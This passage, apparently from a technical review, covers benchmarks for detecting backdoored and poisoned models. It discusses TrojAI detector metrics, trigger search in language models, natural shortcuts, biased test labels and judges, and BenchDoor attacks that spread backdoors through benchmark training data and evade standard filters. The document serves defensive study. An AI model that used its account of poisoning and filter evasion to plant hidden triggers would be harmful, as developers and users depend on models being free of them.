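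A detector can have a good AUC but a poor cross-entropy. Suppose one is tested on 100 models, half of them poisoned. It gives the right answer a probability of 99% on 96 of them, but only one in a million on the other four, two clean and two poisoned. Its AUC is a good 0.92, but its cross-entropy is 0.56, well above the target. Limiting every probability to between 1% and 99% cuts the cross-entropy to 0.19, although the detector still gets the same four models wrong.

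In TrojAI's results, one detector had an AUC of 0.89 on a set of game-playing agents but a cross-entropy of 0.69, the same as always answering 50%. Another had an AUC of 0.71 on image classifiers but a cross-entropy of 6.19, the same as giving the correct answer a probability of 0.2% on every model.

Teams learned to cap their predicted probabilities and spent a lot of time calibrating them, so the programme made AUC the primary measure. But AUC measures only ranking, not calibration, and a buyer checking one model has no others to rank it against. A benchmark should report both AUC and a measure of calibration, along with the share of poisoned models that the detector catches when it wrongly flags, say, 1% of clean ones.

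Separate mitigation rounds scored tools that repair a model, using a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in ASR ÷ ASR before repair) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

The first factor is 1 for clean models. For language models, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, replaces accuracy. In a published snapshot of the language-model leaderboard, the top entry had a fidelity of 0.52. The published averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean, so a tool that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43, only 0.09 lower. The top entry still left an average ASR of 66%.

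### Reading the weights or searching for the trigger

Most of TrojAI's detectors used one of two approaches. One, weight analysis, looks for statistical traces that a backdoor leaves in the model's parameters. The detector computes features of each layer, such as the mean and spread of its weights, and an ordinary classifier learns which features indicate poisoning from models labelled clean or poisoned. As *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) points out, this requires no knowledge of the trigger or the model's outputs.

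*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) describes a simple version that averages the final layer's weights for each class. A backdoored classifier has to send all kinds of images to the target class when they contain the trigger, so the target class tends to have unusually large weights. On TrojAI's image models, this method clearly separated clean models from those whose trigger was a small patch. Triggers that applied a photo filter to the whole image were harder to detect.

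Trigger inversion works from the model's behaviour instead. The detector adds a candidate patch or phrase to ordinary inputs and adjusts it to push the outputs towards a possible target. If a small change produces the target output on nearly every input, the detector flags the model. Neural Cleanse, described earlier, is one example. The search can be slow. In one object-detection round, the limit was 10 minutes per model, but several existing methods would have needed about 50 hours. ODSCAN, a method developed for the programme, cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early.

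The table compares one weight-analysis method with the best results that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion.

| Task | Weights: AUC | Weights: cross-entropy | Inversion: AUC | Inversion: cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware in PDF files | 0.99 | 0.15 | n/a | n/a |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Game-playing agents, first round | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
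| Question answering | 0.95 | 0.09 | n/a | n/a |
| Game-playing agents, second round | 0.95 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Malware in Android apps | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Language models | n/a | n/a | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The "inversion" label is loose, because neither the method described for the game-playing agents nor the two that reached an AUC of 1.00 on language models reconstruct a trigger. The method for game-playing agents measures how sensitive an agent's choices are to what it observes. BAIT, one of the two language-model methods, looks for the attacker's target text. It tries each word in the vocabulary as a first word and checks whether the model continues it in the same way with unusually high probability, whatever the prompt. That works when the target is a fixed sentence, as it was in that round, but it's hard to see how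 it would find a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, where the wording of the responses varies.

Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis became less accurate as model size increased, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. In a large network, a strong backdoor can be built from many tiny changes, which are harder to detect than the larger changes a small network needs. They warn that overfitting may also contribute, because a larger model gives the classifier more features, so the classifier needs more models to train on.

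They judge that trigger inversion was the more successful approach overall, especially in the later rounds with larger models. Those rounds also tended to have fewer training models, which would have made weight analysis less effective regardless of model size. A benchmark can separate the two effects by varying model size and the number of training models independently.

### Looking for triggers in larger language models

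*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark that includes larger models and gives the defender less help. It provides roughly 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, plus matched clean controls. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, no clean reference model and no guarantee that the model is poisoned.

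Three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger found jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A much simpler method worked better. It inserts each of about 24,000 random vocabulary entries into about 150 prompts and ranks the entries by attack success rate (ASR). It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

However, the researchers added the planted trigger to the list of candidates themselves. The test therefore measures whether a defender would recognise the trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding it. A real defender could try every one-word trigger, but 24,000 entries make 576 million two-word combinations.

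Ranking first among candidate triggers also means little if almost every candidate changes the model's behaviour. On one model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates flipped the label. On another model, the planted trigger ranked 345th by attack success rate. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a high-scoring string shows that a behaviour can be elicited, but doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

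A proposed second check aims to separate planted triggers from jailbreak-like strings. It measures how sensitive the link between the model's weights and a behaviour, such as refusing, is to small changes in the input. Planted triggers usually reduced this sensitivity more, so applying a cut-off removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But the method description gives a cut-off of 0.70, while the results use 0.80. The cut-off needs testing on models that weren't used to choose it.

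### Detectors that learn how the test models were made

TrojAI's two object-detection rounds show how much a detector's score can depend on how the organisers built the models. The first round used two network designs and one dataset, and a linear classifier trained on the weights had an AUC of 0.96. The second used more varied designs and datasets, and the same classifier's AUC fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The best AUC for trigger inversion fell only from 0.96 to 0.93.

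Detector performance also depends on how the models were initialized. When models start from different random weights, equivalent neurons end up in different positions, so comparing weights position by position makes little sense. Sorting the weights within each layer first raised the linear classifier's AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on a set of digit classifiers. On models fine-tuned from pretrained networks, where positions do correspond, sorting lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 for one design and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another. A benchmark with only one of these kinds of model would have led to the wrong conclusion about sorting for the other.

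Reese and colleagues also tested detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds. Several detectors that did well in their own round did poorly on the others, though one team's entries generalized better with each new round. Within a round, some entries scored far better on the published training models than on the hidden ones. Scores on the test and holdout sets were similar, so the teams don't seem to have fitted their detectors to the leaderboard.

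That last result is reassuring about the leaderboard, but a holdout set built the same way as the test set can't reveal whether a detector works only on models built that way. To test this, the organisers can exclude some network designs, datasets, trigger types and starting models from the training set, and separately report scores on models that use them.

### Backdoors that seldom work

NIST usually required backdoors to meet a minimum strength. In the language-model round, for example, a poisoned model qualified only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. An attacker who can keep trying until the backdoor works may accept a much lower success rate.

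Reese and colleagues tested existing detectors on some of the models that had failed to qualify. In question answering, the original poisoned models scored above 0.75 for overlap with the attacker's target answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the weaker models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors still worked surprisingly well, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05.

The result was different for language models. Four detectors had a perfect AUC on the original test set, but on models with weaker backdoors their scores varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly chance. The exact scores are unreliable because there were only 12 of these models. "Weaker" meant any ASR below 95%, so the test can't show how weak a backdoor must be before detection starts to fail. Plotting each detector's AUC against ASR, in bands from a few percent to 100%, would show this.

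When a backdoor rarely works, it is unclear whether a detector should flag the model. In ToxScreen, even the strongest backdoor meant to make one 7-billion-parameter model respond negatively worked on only 5% of triggered prompts, compared with 2% of plain ones. That model was trained on poisoned data but has almost no backdoor to find. Benchmark designers have to decide whether "poisoned" refers to the training data or the resulting behaviour, and they should publish every model's attack success rate (ASR) so that readers can apply the other definition.

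### Shortcuts learned without an attacker

A clean model can also behave as if it had a backdoor. If most of the cows in its training images stand on grass, it may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and anyone who notices can exploit this. The TrojAI teams call such shortcuts "natural trojans" or natural vulnerabilities.

Reese and colleagues picked out the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. In most rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. In some rounds, these models had been through stronger adversarial training (training on inputs altered to fool the model). In another round, half of them had been trained on the same dataset, out of 11. These traits are only correlated with false alarms, and many models with the same settings caused none.

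The researchers then tested directly whether clean models have trigger-like weaknesses, using traffic-sign classifiers. For each model, they optimised small patches to make it misread signs. On poisoned models, some patches reproduced the planted trigger. The other patches worked about equally well on clean and poisoned models. Of these, no small patch placed on the sign had an attack success rate above 80%, whereas the planted triggers worked nearly every time.

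Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not seem to distort the programme's scores. The evidence is thin, because the test used a round in which only one of 108 clean models had fooled half the detectors. The result is weak evidence about rounds where the share of such models was 10% or more, which are the ones where natural vulnerabilities could have mattered.

They also tried to find shortcuts in ordinary data. A satellite image classifier had a different error rate on military sites photographed between 8 and 9 a.m. than on those photographed at other times. The difference was far too large to be chance (a z-score of −14.3), but a z-score grows with the number of images as well as the size of the gap, so it doesn't show how useful the shortcut would be to an attacker.

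### What counts as a false positive

Flagging a clean model is a mistake if the user is investigating a supplier and needs to know whether anyone tampered with the model, but it may not be if the user is deciding whether to deploy the model and cares about what it might do.

| Model that the detector flags | Did someone tamper with it? | Does it have a weakness to fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor that works | Yes | Yes |
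| Poisoned training data, but the trigger has no effect | Yes | Not at present |
| Clean model with an exploitable shortcut | No, so a false positive | Yes |
| Clean model that many odd strings can jailbreak | No, so a false positive | Yes |
| Clean model with no such weakness | No, so a false positive | No, so a false positive |

Detectors that name a trigger raise the same problem at a finer level. Hughes and colleagues tied one backdoor to various names for a US president, and the names of two other presidents also activated it up to 97% of the time. A detector that reported one of the other presidents' names would not match the attacker's records, but it would have found a real way to activate the backdoor. Scoring whether the detector flags the model separately from which trigger it names avoids counting this as a complete failure.

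False positives also matter far more in use than on a test set where half the models are backdoored. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Nine out of ten flags are correct on that test set, but fewer than one in 100 is correct if only one model in 1,000 is backdoored.

Small test sets can't establish that a detector's false-positive rate is low. TrojAI's first language-model round had 12 test models. If six were clean and a detector flagged none of them, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean models with no false alarms, and the largest TrojAI test set had 252 models.

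## Keeping test labels, judges and benchmarks free of the same corruption

Every measure of bias compares a model's output with something the tester treats as correct, such as a test label, a judge model's verdict or a person's opinion. If that standard shares the injected bias, a model loses points for resisting it.

The damage starts well before the wrong model wins. Suppose a share c of the test items are conflict items, where the bias and the truth disagree, and the test set has the biased label on a share s of them. A model that is always right scores 1 − c × s. A model that follows the bias on every conflict item and makes no other mistakes scores 1 − c × (1 − s). The truthful model's lead is therefore

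c × (1 − 2s).

If a fifth of the items are conflict items, the lead is 20 points with perfect test labels, 8 points when 30% of the conflict items have the biased label, and zero at 50%. Above 50%, the biased model scores higher, as it did in the restaurant-review example.

### Four sources of gold labels

A program can check some answers by running code or comparing numbers. This is the most independent source of test labels, but it covers few of the behaviours that matter here, since nobody can compute whether a response is too flattering. Answer keys also contain mistakes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* mentions that Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its set of hard maths problems, after an internal review, and cites a news report that a third of the problems were faulty.

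Independent experts can judge the rest, though they are slow and often disagree. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), two experts separately rated 222 disputed items. They agreed on 75.7% at first and 93.2% after discussing their differences. Discussion corrects careless mistakes, but it also lets one expert persuade the other, so the first-round labels are worth publishing too.

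In blind relabelling, new annotators work without seeing the original label or any model's answer. This costs more than asking people to confirm a label because it takes longer. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) found that people took about twice as long to classify objects in photographs without a suggested class. Few benchmark builders can afford to relabel everything, and the choice of which items to relabel can itself introduce bias.

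The builder can also construct items whose answers are known in advance, for example by adding flattery to a response already known to be wrong. But an edit can change the answer, and constructed items may not resemble real ones. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark for judge models out of rewritten responses and had to discard 163 of 1,341 pairs (12%) because the supposedly wrong answer matched the right one.

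A reasonable compromise is to use the cheapest adequate source for most items and add a second, independent source for the conflict items, since the bias shows only on those items.

### Rankings that changed with the labels

Nahum's group studied four public datasets that label whether one text is factually consistent with another. Four language models, each with several prompts, labelled 160 examples from each dataset. Experts then relabelled every example on which the models' combined answer differed from the original label, without seeing either answer. They found errors in 6% to 21% of the original labels, depending on the dataset.

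The corrections raised the scores of all seven language models that worked from instructions alone. GPT-4's AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.93. But the corrections lowered the scores of two models fine-tuned on other examples from the same datasets, and one fell from second place to eighth out of nine. One would expect this if the fine-tuned models had learned the original annotators' mistakes and gained points for repeating them under the original test labels.

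However, the method itself accounts for part of the change. The experts looked only at examples where the combined models disagreed with the label, so a correction could only turn one of the combined models' mistakes into a success. Any mistake the models shared with the original annotators stayed in the "gold" labels. Relabelling a random sample of the undisputed examples would have shown how many there were.

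The models in that study are now old, but later work on images suggests the same. Penquitt and colleagues relabelled whole images from four object-detection datasets, mostly without relying on the original labels. They found 40% more objects than the original labels in COCO (everyday scenes) and 60% more in KITTI (driving scenes). They describe model rankings as largely stable, but on KITTI the order reversed. RT-DETR, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3 on the standard accuracy score, while Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4.

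KITTI's original labels omit some regions of each image by design, while the new ones cover everything visible, so some of that drop reflects a change in the task. Still, the trained detectors had probably learned to skip what the original annotators skipped, and those omissions counted as correct under the original test labels.

Automatic searches for label errors don't yet replace relabelling. Penquitt and colleagues tried three published methods on the real errors they had found, and none did better than ranking the detector's unmatched predictions by confidence.

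### Suggested answers shift annotators

The same project measured how suggested classes affect annotators. In the main task, at least 11 annotators per object saw a suggested class and either confirmed it or picked another. For samples of 1,000 objects, 11 annotators also classified the objects without a suggestion. The table gives the average share of annotators who chose the suggested class.

| Objects | Without the suggestion | With the suggestion | Difference, in points |
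|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, kitchen items | 73.4% | 90.2% | +16.8 |
| COCO, accessories | 77.2% | 91.4% | +14.2 |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 84.5% | 91.5% | +7.0 |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 82.7% | 88.8% | +6.1 |
| KITTI | 88.6% | 86.8% | −1.8 |

The task without suggestions also mixed up the classes, to stop annotators falling into a rhythm, so the differences could come from either change. Not every shift is a mistake, because a suggestion may help someone recognise a blurry fork. But if a model supplies the suggestions, some of its errors will end up in the test labels.

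A statistical correction helps only partly. For kitchen items, the researchers multiplied the suggested class's share by 0.3 and rescaled the shares to add up to 1, which turns 90% agreement into 73%. The average excess fell from 16.8 points to 7.2. They needed labels collected without suggestions to choose the factor, so a benchmark that uses such a correction still has to collect some.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested what happens when annotators see suggestions from the same model that their labels will later be used to evaluate. They had 410 crowdworkers assign themes to quotes from community discussions, some with labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama and some without. Workers readily accepted the suggestions, which changed the distribution of labels, and the models scored significantly higher against the assisted labels than against unassisted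 ones.

The workers were no faster with suggestions, but they reported more confidence. They also failed simple comprehension questions about as often as before, so an ordinary attention check would not have revealed the shift. Themes are partly a matter of opinion, so the assisted labels may be no worse than the others, but they aren't independent enough to use for scoring the model that suggested them.

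### Auditing a model judge

Lai and colleagues started from JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs of responses, one correct and one subtly wrong. A "teacher" model rewrites the wrong response to appeal to a possible bias in the judge, such as a preference for novelty or long explanations, while keeping it wrong. The judge then chooses between the two. When it picks the wrong one, it has to explain why, and the teacher uses the explanation to propose further biases. The researchers keep any bias that raises the judge's error rate at all.

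That rule is lenient. For one judge, it admitted a bias that raised the error rate only from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs out of 620.

To build the harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, they made ten biased versions of each pair, 6,200 in all. They kept the 1,341 that another model, Qwen3-32B, got wrong with the responses in either order. After human checks, 1,178 remained. These are the error rates of five judges, where guessing would give 50%:

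| Judge | JudgeBench | JudgeBench-Pro | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% | 30.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% | 24.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% | 8.5 |

The injected bias doesn't account for all of the 25.9-point average rise, because keeping only pairs that Qwen3-32B misjudged also selects pairs that were hard to begin with. There is no comparison with each judge's error rate on the original versions of those pairs.

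Some of the judges' errors may be due to the length of the rewritten responses. In a test on another dataset, one judge's error rate rose from 24.9% to 46.4% after the rewriting, then fell to 27.9% when the researchers cut the rewritten responses to their original length. They read the remaining three-point increase as evidence of bias beyond a preference for long answers. But cutting may also have removed some of the biased material, so it's unclear how much length mattered. Length is a less likely explanation in JudgeBench-Pro, where the rewritten responses are only about 8% longer than the originals.

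The ten biases were found in tests of a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, but they also misled much larger models from other companies. Choosing a judge from a different developer, or taking a vote among several, therefore does not guarantee independence. The five judges date from 2024 and 2025, so anyone using a newer one has to measure its error rates again.

### People who check a model's answers

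Human evaluators tend to agree with a system they believe is competent. In the first of two experiments in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people two-choice questions about law, medicine and an invented language. Participants made a first guess, then questioned a chatbot they knew was usually right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the chatbot's own 75%. The odds they gave the chatbot's answer typically rose about 4.5-fold when it was right, but also doubled when it was wrong.

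Half the participants had first read arguments for both answers. They did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly more than the other group's.

More time and access to the web didn't solve the problem. In the second experiment, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. That half answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for the other half. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75%. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

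These participants were not specialists, and experts might resist better. But overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a human checker. Accuracy on the model's wrong outputs is more informative, because someone who always agrees with the model scores zero there. A benchmark can also have evaluators record their own answer before they see the model's, and hide whether a response came from the poisoned model or the control.

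### When a benchmark spreads the poison

Corruption can also spread from a benchmark to the models that developers test on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* points out that developers compete on benchmark scores and look for training data that raises them, so an attacker can offer them such data with a backdoor in it. Unlike conventional poisoning, this attack gives developers an incentive to use the poisoned data.

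The researchers fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, on three tasks: multiple-choice knowledge questions, tweet sentiment, and harmless questions about sensitive topics. They poisoned between 2% and 10% of the examples, depending on the task. The benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and route. The ranges below cover all three tasks and both models.

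| How the poison reaches training | Rise in benchmark score, in points | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data, with the benchmark untouched | 2.3 to 37.3 | 91.7% to 100% |
| The developer trains on a poisoned test set | 19.4 to 53.2 | 87.3% to 100% |
| The developer trains on paraphrases of a poisoned test set | 19.2 to 42.8 | 94.3% to 100% |
| The same, after removing paraphrases too similar to the test set | 17.5 to 42.1 | 90.3% to 100% |
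| Poisoned training data, plus a shortcut planted in both training and test data | 14.8 to 46.8 | 82.3% to 100% |

The shortcut in the last row is a harmless-looking feature of the questions that gives away the right answer, so a model that learns it scores well without getting better at the task.

For two of the three tasks, the rises are measured against the same model before any fine-tuning, and clean data of the same kind would have raised its score too. Training on test questions raises scores with or without poison. When the researchers put more poison into the training data and left the benchmark unchanged, the rise got smaller. The data are useful despite the poison, and a developer who compared them with an equally large clean dataset might well prefer the clean one. The experiments also don't show that real developers would adopt the poisoned data, and the researchers ran each combination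 only once.

Two standard filters missed nearly all the poison. One removes text that looks unusual. Set to flag at most 5% of clean examples, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned knowledge questions and none of the poison in the other tasks. The other removes examples that are hard for the model to fit, but the poisoned examples were easier to fit than nearly all the clean ones. Removing the easiest examples instead would have worked almost perfectly here, and the researchers suggest it may help. But a developer who didn't suspect this attack would have little reason to try it, and an attacker who expected it could adapt. The researchers also call for closer scrutiny of benchmarks and the training data that come with them.

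### Checks a benchmark can run on itself

- **Hidden items.** Keeping part of the test set private stops developers from training on it, which closes the three routes that reuse test data. It does nothing about poisoned training data, because the developer needs only the score to be tempted. A large gap between scores on public and hidden items of equal difficulty suggests that a model has trained on the public ones. The organisers should also say who paid for the benchmark and who can see the hidden part. Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath only after OpenAI had announced its results on it.

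- **Fresh triggers.** Each round needs new triggers of several kinds, so that nobody can tune a defence to the published ones. A builder who uses a language model to reword test items also has to confirm that the triggers are still there. In the BenchDoor experiments, paraphrasing almost always preserved triggers that were part of the topic or answer format, but it removed every rare string. A benchmark that missed this would report an ASR near zero for a backdoor that still worked.

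- **Reworded questions.** Changing the instructions and layout without changing the meaning can expose a planted shortcut. If the score drops sharply, the model was probably relying on the old wording.

- **A judge audit.** The judge sees pairs with verified answers, first as they are and then with the injected bias added to the wrong response, in both orders. The difference in its error rate on the same pairs measures how far it shares the bias. With 400 pairs, if the judge newly fails on 40 and newly succeeds on 20, the rise is 5 points, plus or minus 3.8. Human evaluators can take the same test.

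- **Blind relabelling of a random sample.** The sample should include items on which every model and annotator agreed, because a shared mistake causes no disagreement.

- **A model known to be biased.** The builder trains one model to follow the injected bias and runs it through the finished benchmark next to the control. If the biased model doesn't score clearly worse on the conflict items, the labels or the judge need fixing before anyone else's model is tested.
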